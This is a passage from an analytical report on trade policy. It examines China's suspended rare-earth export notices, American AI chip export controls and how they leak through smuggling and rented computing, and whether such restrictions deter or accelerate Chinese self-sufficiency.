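The broadest rule was *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), issued by China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM). It required foreign companies to get a Chinese permit before exporting certain magnets, parts containing them and materials used in chipmaking, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. The ministry would normally refuse military buyers and would decide case by case on items for making advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. It also planned to refuse companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, an approach similar to the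 Affiliates Rule.

The 0.1% test was due to apply from December 1, but it never took effect because China suspended all six notices on November 7. Other provisions did take effect, including permit requirements for the listed items made in China and, according to CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*, for rare-earth technology.

Pillsbury suggests that China may have been responding to the Affiliates Rule. The Gansu government's *China defends rare earth export controls* reports the commerce ministry's complaint that the United States had introduced a string of restrictions in the 20 days after trade talks in Madrid. But officials are unlikely to have drafted six technical notices in ten days. They probably prepared them earlier and waited for an occasion to publish them.

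The notices would also have made it harder for other countries to build substitutes. One covered processing equipment, and another required Chinese citizens and companies to get a licence before giving substantial help to foreign rare-earth or magnet plants. By suspending both, China gave its rivals more time to buy this equipment and help. The savings could be large. For one important step in making high-performance magnets, there is only one equipment supplier outside China, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much, according to the International Energy Agency. The opportunity was limited, though, because China had already banned exports of rare-earth processing technology in 2023.

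### What the two sides traded

China's commerce ministry described the two one-year suspensions as an exchange in a statement that Pillsbury quotes. According to the White House's summary, the rest of the deal mainly covered tariffs, fentanyl, soybean purchases, shipping and Chinese investigations of American chip companies.

In their published terms, neither government offered to drop its rule if the other stopped investing in a technology. China did demand restraint, but on new American restrictions rather than American mines. Trivium thought Beijing wanted a full pause in hostile measures while talks continued.

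China's MOFCOM also assured civilian buyers that its controls "are not export bans" and that it would approve compliant applications for civil use. Buyers who believed this had less reason to look for other suppliers. But the assurance depended on how buyers would use the goods, not on whether their governments paid for new mines, so q1 and q0 were about equal for investment in mines.

Both governments used their rules as bargaining chips. A government loses little credibility by suspending a rule in exchange for a concession. Each can still revive its rule if the other does, so each rule may deter enforcement of the other. On November 9, 2026, both governments extended their suspensions to the same date, which is consistent with each fearing the other's response. They also had a simpler reason to wait, since Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen later that month, according to The Straits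 Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

The truce has not prevented narrower restrictions. In June 2026, China added ten American companies, including a rare-earth company based in Nevada, to its export control list, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026).

### What caused the investment in rare earths?

Governments and companies outside China have announced many new rare-earth projects since 2025. In *China’s rare earth clampdown backfired*, Gracelin Baskaran of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that China's restrictions led its rivals to coordinate their investments and that its leverage "will only go down". But China enforced some of the restrictions she describes.

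China began requiring export permits for seven other rare earths in April 2025, and the suspension did not cover those controls. Thakare and Verma's *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification* reports that China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell by about three-quarters in two months. Some carmakers cut production or temporarily closed factories. China later granted licences and exports recovered, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, but magnets made outside China still sold at a significant premium.

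The White House said China would issue general licences that amounted to removing the controls it had imposed since 2023. Pillsbury found no mention of such licences for the April controls in the Chinese announcements that followed. In 2026, the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA. Manufacturers outside China therefore had an immediate reason to find other suppliers, whatever they expected to happen to the October rules.

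The dates rule out the October controls as the original cause of several of the best-known investments:

| Action | Date | Could the October rules have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House order to speed up mineral projects | March 2025 | No, it came before the April controls too |
| First separation of heavy rare earths in Malaysia | May 2025 | No, and the plant was already under way before April |
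| Pentagon agreement to buy $400 million of shares in the miner MP Materials | July 2025 | No |
| Apple's $500 million commitment to buy American-made magnets | July 2025 | No |
| American loan of up to $10 billion for a mineral stockpile | February 2026 | Possibly |
| G7 target to buy no more than 60% of rare earths from any one outside country by 2030 | June 2026 | Possibly |

The stockpile is the most plausible response to a suspended rule, since a stockpile is useful mainly if supplies stop later. But it may also have been a response to the April controls, which had just shown that supplies could stop, or to China's tightening of controls on exports to Japan in January 2026.

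Spending totals do not separate these causes either. Al Jazeera's *أمريكا.. مليارات الدولارات لمواجهة هيمنة الصين على المعادن النادرة*, citing a Wall Street Journal analysis, puts American government investment in rare-earth and magnet projects at $7.6 billion in the 18 months to June 2026, excluding share purchases. That period began before either set of Chinese controls. The report also describes a law that will widen a ban on Chinese materials in American defence purchases in 2027, so military suppliers would have needed new sources even if China had restricted nothing.

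Public finance commitments for critical minerals in advanced economies reached about $65 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 level, according to the IEA. Much of that money had not been paid out. Total investment in critical minerals fell 9% that year, mainly because lithium companies cut back. The government commitments may reflect fear of China, but private investors still wanted a return.

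A better test would use the differences between the two sets of controls. In October, China added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, which the April controls did not cover. If the suspended rules had an effect of their own, spending on separating these five metals should have risen after October relative to spending on the metals China had not restricted. Neither the IEA nor Thakare and Verma break down investment this way. The test would not work well for mines, which produce many rare earths together.

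#### Whether a suspended rule could justify the spending

The IEA's estimates make it possible to apply the substitution condition, q × s × L > K. The agency estimates that full enforcement of the October rules would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, and that building enough capacity to meet demand for magnet rare earths outside China would cost about $60 billion over ten years. If the new capacity prevented the whole loss, a 1% chance of a one-year cut-off would be enough to justify building it.

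This calculation is too generous, because $6.5 trillion is the value of the output at risk, and factories could save some of it by using stocks or changing their designs. If the true loss were a tenth as large and the new capacity prevented half of it, the chance of a cut-off would have to exceed 18%. A government might reasonably believe the chance is that high if the rule is set to return automatically on a fixed date. As in Kooi's model, private firms would probably still invest too little without public money.

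The October rules could therefore have justified investment by themselves. But a government that had seen car factories close in the spring might have thought investment was justified even without the rules.

#### How much protection the investment has bought

In 2025, the leading refining country's share rose for most critical minerals, but new American projects and higher Malaysian output slightly reduced China's share of rare-earth refining. The IEA expects mines outside China to be able to produce over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035, but planned factories there could turn only about 18,000 tonnes into metals, alloys and magnets.

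Jamasmie (2026) reports in *Billions in US-funded rare earths are Asia-bound* that American-backed producers are selling much of their output to Japan and South Korea because the United States cannot yet make enough magnets. These sales still help countries outside China, but they leave American manufacturers dependent on foreign factories.

Japan's experience after China halted shipments to it in 2010 suggests that the next stage will be slow. Japan cut its demand for rare earths by 30% and helped finance a separation plant in Malaysia. It is still the largest buyer of Chinese magnets, according to Baskaran.

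### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last week in office. Under the rule, eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

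Exporters were due to start complying with the main provisions on May 15, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. But the administration was slow to remove the text, and that autumn the law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote that the rule was still in the export regulations and was confusing exporters.

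The rule was a weak threat against Chinese investment because China was already barred from buying the best American chips, and holding back on AI would not have moved it into a better category. The rule was partly a denial measure, meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries.

A government in the middle group could double its national limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Companies could get larger allowances if they met security standards. These terms rewarded countries for building data centres that the United States could supervise, and did not require them to build fewer.

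The limits also gave these countries a reason to look for other suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that they might turn to China. But four months was too short to develop a substitute, and China had few advanced chips to spare. Customers could more easily have stockpiled American chips before May. Demand for AI chips was already growing quickly, so a rise in orders would not show that customers were stockpiling.

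In the week of the withdrawal, Trump visited the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates announced large projects using American chips. The administration had replaced a general rule with separate bargains. The Gulf states could offer large orders and investment in the United States, and they won their bargains without threatening restrictions of their own, a tactic China later used with rare earths.

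### The ZTE order

The American order against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, was suspended at first, but unlike in the other cases, the government later enforced it fully for about three months. In March 2017, ZTE agreed to plead guilty to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and accepted penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department also imposed a seven-year ban on supplying ZTE with American goods, but suspended it on condition that the company obeyed the settlement.

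ZTE then told officials that it had disciplined the employees involved, but it had paid 35 of them full bonuses. The Commerce Department activated the ban in April 2018. ZTE depended so heavily on American components that it stopped its main operations within a month.

This threat had an unusually clear condition, and ZTE stood to lose far more from a ban than it could gain by violating that condition. If sparing those employees was worth 1 to ZTE and the ban meant a loss of 100, lying made sense only if ZTE believed it would raise the chance of a ban by less than 1 percentage point. ZTE may have thought nobody would check or that officials would never use such a severe penalty. Its managers may also have cared more about protecting colleagues than about a loss that would fall mainly on shareholders.

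Trump said in May that he was working with Xi to get ZTE back into business, and he linked the case to a larger trade deal. The Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final version. In June, ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. The department lifted the ban in July but kept a new, suspended ten-year ban in place. The compliance team addressed a weakness of the 2017 threat by making future violations easier to detect.

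None of these terms limited Chinese spending on chips. Beijing took the episode as a warning that Washington could close one of China's largest technology companies within weeks, and that danger remained after the ban was lifted. In May 2018, while the ban was still in force, Xi told Chinese scientists that the country could not obtain core technologies by asking for them, buying them or begging for them.

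China had already chosen self-sufficiency before the ZTE order. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015. A second chip fund, with about 204 billion yuan, followed in October 2019. By then the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List and imposed tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods, so the increase in funding cannot be attributed to the ZTE order alone.

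## AI chip controls that are in force but leak

The United States has restricted AI chip sales to China since October 2022 and has never suspended the controls as a whole. Yet Chinese companies have smuggled in restricted chips, rented others in foreign data centres, and bought weaker or older chips that the rules allowed.

China could not have avoided these controls by holding back, so they can work only by denying it chips. The more chips get through, the less effective the controls are.

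### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule on October 7, 2022, covering advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). In *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell list three US aims: to keep high-end chips from China, to stop China from making its own by withholding design software and machines, and to stop it from making the machines by withholding their parts.

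The last two aims concern substitutes. In the substitution condition, q × s × L > K, a threat raises q and so gives the target more reason to build a substitute. Withholding tools raises K, the cost of building, and so gives it less reason. A declaration can raise K only if the sender enforces it.

| Date | What Washington changed | Main Nvidia chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | A100 and H100 |
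| October 2023 | Tightened the performance test and added tools and countries | A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, more tools and more foreign-made goods | None directly |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for a weaker chip made for China | H20 |
| August 2025 | Allowed licensed sales of that chip | H20 |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing a stronger chip case by case | H200 |
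| November 2026 | Restricted chips for data centres that rent to Chinese companies | All advanced AI chips |

Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that stayed within the limits. These chips brought in about a fifth of its data-centre revenue until BIS barred them in October 2023, according to Epoch AI. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS barred them by measuring performance density instead of the speed of the links between chips. The much weaker H20 followed in February 2024 and made up about 13% of revenue until April 2025. For two and a half years, the controls lowered the quality of the chips China could buy but left Nvidia with a large Chinese business.

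The December 2024 rule targeted the supply chain. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists new controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

After Washington required a licence for the H20, Nvidia sold none in China the following quarter, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Trump authorised licensed sales in August 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume chip sales to get China to restart shipments of key materials, which would mean that China's counterthreat worked.

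The H200 is a much better chip than the H20. Trump agreed to its sale in late 2025, and a rule of January 15, 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough chips. The American government also takes 25% of the revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

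Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got all the chips they requested, but Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested.

Far fewer chips may have reached China. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. It then stopped shipping them, even to buyers with licences.

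Beijing was also discouraging purchases. When H20 sales resumed, official guidance and state media warned companies not to rely on American chips, according to *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that supports the controls. China later effectively blocked most H200 imports to help domestic chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Buyers also faced contradictory rules, because they had to use their H200s inside China but Beijing had told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

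Both of the Clayton model's motives for a ban could apply here. Beijing may take the American threat seriously, or it may want customers for Huawei whatever Washington does. Either way, a fall in chip imports is partly China's own choice.

### How many chips leak

Smugglers hide their shipments, so every estimate of leakage is indirect. Epoch AI started from indictments and press investigations, which point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022. Epoch AI then allowed for undetected smuggling and reached a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

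The chips in documented smuggling cases alone equal about a quarter of those China bought legally or made itself, which implies that legal purchases and domestic production supplied about 1.2 million chips. Smuggled chips would then make up 19% of China's computing power at the bottom of the range, 35% at the median and 57% at the top. That range is too wide to say with confidence whether smuggling is a modest supplement or China's largest source.

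Other researchers used different evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) counted chips that sellers openly offered on Chinese websites. It also made a broader estimate for 2024, which Quartz reports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese records of server imports from Malaysia with Malaysian records of the same trade. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

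| Source | What it estimates | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Banned Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| CNAS | Stock implied by online listings in December 2024 | About 100,000 H100s |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled computing power through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | Server trade that China recorded and Malaysia did not, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion |
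| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts |

At 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.15 million of them. That is within Epoch AI's range, although the figure may include chips that arrived in 2026, and newer chips do more work for the same power.

FDD argues that the black market proves the controls work. Smuggled chips come in small, irregular batches at high prices and without warranties, while training a large model needs a steady supply of matching hardware. But Quartz reports plans to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen Chinese data centres, so some buyers expected to get usable quantities. The average of roughly 3,000 chips per site is enough for serious training, though not for the largest models.

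Licensed exports could have supplied more computing power than smuggling did. An H200 has about the computing power of an H100, so the H200 exports approved in 2025–26 would have added roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents if every chip had shipped. That is a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

Leakage also weakens the target's incentive to build substitutes. In the earlier example, a substitute that cost 15 saved the target 21 on average. If smuggling and renting would recover 45 of the 100 that the target loses in a cut-off, the substitute saves less than 12 on average, so it is no longer worth building at a cost of 15. A government that wants a domestic chip industry may then have to subsidise it or keep foreign chips out.

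### Why enforcement is weak

BIS has few people for this work. At times, only two officers reportedly checked buyers in China. The bureau has also become much slower at processing licences in the past few years, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. BIS expects its newest rule to add about a hundred applications a year.

Pressure from industry may matter as much as staffing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, after the case became a public scandal. Nvidia said it had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. If the reports are right, they fit Bapat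 and Kwon's prediction that a government will be lenient when its own firms dominate the target's market.

Chinese buyers can expect a good chance of getting their chips whether the controls leak because of staffing or because of lobbying.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that couldn't import the best chips could rent them abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 BIS barred the export of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether the ban covered rentals.

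Data centres then multiplied in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that sites in Malaysia and Indonesia that probably have Chinese tenants added computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips between January and October 2026. It also estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's total computing power and a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models.

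The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above that limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

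BIS now maintains that renting AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says will surprise many of the companies involved. If BIS is right, the United States had a restriction in force for three years without enforcing it, while Chinese use of rented chips boomed. This is not a fair test of deterrence, though, because companies that thought renting was legal had no penalty to fear, so their q1 was close to zero.

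The weeks around the new rule are a better test of how suppliers react. In early November, before BIS released the rule, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. After the release, the chipmakers TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea paused some shipments to Chinese companies, including phone makers. ChinaTalk expects Commerce to approve most of the phone chips eventually. Like exporters to Russia in 2022, these suppliers gave up business before anyone had refused a licence.

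How much computing power the rule will deny China is uncertain. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said how it will judge applications. BIS will also have to decide how broadly to read the rule's exemption for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops would set back China's supply of frontier computing power by a little over a month as of the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore set it back five or six months.

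Rhodium Group compared strict enforcement of all the controls with a looser, deal-making approach. Its figures are the ratio of the computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms:

| Approach | 2027 | 2030, if China expands its chip output well | 2030, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Strict enforcement raises the 2030 ratio from 3 to 5 if China's own production grows rapidly, and from 5 to 17 if it doesn't. Enforcement therefore helps Washington most if China's substitutes fail, which makes the controls on chipmaking tools at least as important as those on chips.

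### What leaks did to CoCom

CoCom, the Cold War export-control group, also had rules that were in force but leaked. It operated from 1949 to 1994 and eventually had 17 members. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno find it hard to say whether CoCom worked. The Soviet Union remained a military rival for four decades, but the West kept its technological lead. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

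Neither figure measures the effect of the controls alone. Lind and Mastanduno think the most important cause of the gap was that the Soviet economy was poor at developing civilian technology and at spreading what it obtained from abroad. Chinese firms are much better at both, so the same amount of leakage should help China more.

The Toshiba–Kongsberg case also shows how late violations can be detected. American analysts learned of the illegal sales only after the machines had been used to make Soviet submarines quieter. Something similar may have happened with AI chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for six leading models. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

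Shivakumar and colleagues reject the analogy to Cold War controls, partly because chips are small and easy to hide, while many of the technologies at issue then were large. They are more hopeful about controls on chipmaking equipment, which is heavy and hard to install and maintain. But the machinery Toshiba and Kongsberg sold the Soviets was heavy too. Its size didn't prevent the leak, which happened because suppliers in allied countries broke the rules.

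### Chinese investment before and after the controls

| Period | State chip funds | AI chips | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019 | Nvidia's A100 dominant | State plan to build data centres in western China |
| October 2022 to the end of 2024 | 344 billion yuan in 2024 | About 200,000 Huawei chips and a million legal Nvidia chips in 2024 | Work starts at Huawei's Horinger site in October 2023 |
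| 2025 | | Domestic makers supply about 40% of China's AI processors | First Horinger building opens, with 19,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2026 | | Domestic share projected at about half | Horinger reaches 81,000 H100-equivalents by August |

The 2024 chip counts come from Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The 40% share is an estimate by the bank UBS, which expects it to reach nearly 90% in 2028, according to Hindustan Times. The 2026 projection comes from the research firm TrendForce, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

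A new chip fund was launched every five years, both before and after the controls. The second was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. Growth sped up slightly, but with only three funds, that could easily reflect a richer government or the worldwide boom in AI.

China's total computing power is growing fast. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China's supply to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of it from American-designed chips. The forecast predates the remote-access rule. Private spending has risen too. *United States vs China*, a market commentary by Heffernan (2026), reports that Goldman Sachs projected China's largest internet companies would spend about $102 billion in 2026, compared with $764 billion for their American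 counterparts.

China's chipmaking equipment has improved least. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, still cannot produce the most advanced chips, largely because it has trouble getting high-end tools. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable.

Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market can be a misleading measure of its progress, because the company is falling further behind Nvidia in total output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei will produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI expects memory to be the main bottleneck until about 2028 and the performance of each chip to matter more after that.

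#### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a capacity of 170 megawatts and a capital cost of $6.4 billion for the Horinger site. The site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI worked out the site's power use from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then combined this with what it knew about Huawei's chip sales.

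Colossus 2 thus has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same power, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, so Colossus 2 must also have more than five times as much power. China could supply that much electricity to one site, but it would not have enough chips to use it.

Land clearing at Horinger began a year and a day after the first controls and nine days before BIS announced the second round, so the site can't be a response to the second round. The first round is only one possible reason for the site, which is part of an earlier state plan for western data centres. The controls may also have influenced Huawei's choice of chips less than it seems, since Huawei would probably have used its own chips in its own data centre anyway.

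### Did the controls drive self-reliance?

Shivakumar and colleagues argue that the controls led China to "an all-out, government-backed effort" to make its own chips. Their main example is Huawei, which seemed to be in permanent decline after the American restrictions of 2019 but by 2024 was selling new products with advanced Chinese-made chips. One of its smartphone lines had 33 components from China and five from elsewhere.

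Their best evidence is a change in Chinese government spending. The government had put most of its money into chip factories because it assumed Chinese firms could keep buying Western technology. It now also spends heavily on research. A self-sufficiency plan that predated the controls would not by itself explain why the spending shifted afterwards.

FDD replies that China chose self-reliance before the American chip controls began to take shape after 2019, citing the chip fund of 2014 and the industrial plans from 2015. Others trace the policy to China's science and technology plan of 2006, which already included major projects on chips and chipmaking equipment. In FDD's view, the controls made these plans harder to carry out by withholding lithography machines, memory and design software. It adds that Chinese technology founders say the controls limit their growth more than shortages of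 money or engineers do.

The drive began before the controls, so they did not start it, but they may have sped it up, because a government can spend more on a plan it already has. The Huawei example also has a weakness, because some of the "domestic" chips now in use may be products of leakage. Shivakumar and colleagues report that Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make about 2 million chiplets for its Ascend processors. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so that would be enough for about a million processors, nearly ten times the roughly 105,000 that Xataka reports at Horinger.

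The sources disagree mostly because Shivakumar and colleagues describe how hard China is trying, and expect breakthroughs, while FDD describes what China can make now. Both could be right if the controls increased spending on substitutes but made each yuan buy less. This would fit Ma and colleagues' finding that a country can do more research and still lose technology, although research on computers and electronics also fell in their simulation.

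FDD also argues that lifting the controls would speed up substitution, because Chinese firms could stockpile American parts and copy them. If so, declaring a restriction without enforcing it would be Washington's worst policy for slowing China's chip industry, because it warns Chinese firms while they can still buy the parts and machines.

Even a control that keeps out most chips may do little to widen the gap between American and Chinese AI models. Shivakumar and colleagues cite the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, whose R1 model roughly matched leading American models in January 2025. FDD counters that DeepSeek relied on chips that predated the controls or were rented abroad, and SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. The Institute for Progress puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind, although the United States has about 16 times as much computing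 power for training. One reason the gap is not larger is distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

### Which of the four answers fits

| Answer | What it predicts for China | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations deter | Less spending on AI and chips after each step | Spending rose |
| They do nothing | The same purchases and the same investment in substitutes | Firms smuggled and rented chips; domestic chips gained share |
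| They signal resolve only | New expectations but unchanged investment | Beijing warned against relying on American chips; investment rose |
| They speed up self-sufficiency | More effort on substitutes, especially for restricted goods | Effort rose, but output stayed far behind |

Deterrence is the answer that fits these figures least well. They give no evidence that China would have spent even more without the controls, though a supporter could argue that it would have.

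The controls affect trade, since nobody would pay smugglers' prices for a chip that is easy to buy legally. But they may have had no effect on the state chip funds, which continued at five-year intervals.

Signalling is harder to judge because Washington sent mixed signals. It barred the H20 and then allowed it, and it licensed the H200 while writing a rule against renting the same chip. Chinese officials who treated access as temporary even while Washington allowed sales were probably being reasonable. But the prediction that investment stays the same holds only if China would have spent more on substitutes anyway.

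The argument that controls encourage Chinese self-sufficiency fits the evidence best, provided it refers to effort rather than results. It does not fit equipment, where China most needs substitutes but has had the least success producing them. China's purchasing rules alone would also produce a fast-growing domestic market share, so that growth is not clear evidence of the controls' effect.

### How to separate denial, threat and China's own plans

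A Chinese company may buy a Huawei chip because it can't get an Nvidia one, because it fears losing access to Nvidia chips later, or because Beijing told it to. All three causes raise Huawei's market share, so that figure can't be used to separate them. The timing of purchases doesn't help much either, because the causes grew stronger together. ChatGPT also appeared less than two months after the first controls of October 2022 and set off a worldwide rush for AI chips, so Chinese investment would have risen sharply even without the controls.

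Comparing products could better separate the effect of threatened restrictions from the effect of denial. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese spending on substitutes rose by 60% for goods that Washington restricted and actually withheld, by 40% for goods it only threatened to restrict, and by 30% for goods in China's plans that nobody threatened to restrict. If the goods were otherwise alike, China's plans and the AI boom would account for 30 points, the threat for another 10, and denial for the last 20. Researchers could start with memory chips. CXMT makes both ordinary memory and the high-bandwidth kind that BIS restricted in December 2024, and Beijing wants self-sufficiency in both. But demand for high-bandwidth memory was rising faster because of AI, so researchers would have to allow for that.

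Under the H200 licences, Tencent got all the chips it asked for and Alibaba got 8% of its request, although both faced the same government in Beijing and the same risk of future restrictions. If Alibaba then bought many more domestic chips than Tencent, relative to their needs, denial would be a likely cause. But the comparison is imperfect because Alibaba has its own chip design subsidiary and may have asked for far more than it expected to receive.

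To isolate the effect of the threat, researchers can compare firms that can all still buy everything but face different risks of losing access under the suspended Affiliates Rule. If the rule returned, a company would lose access if blacklisted owners held 55% of it, but not if they held 45%. If companies just above the 50% line spent more on substitutes than those just below it, the difference would probably come from the threat alone. The comparison should use ownership from before September 2025, because owners may have sold shares to get below the line.
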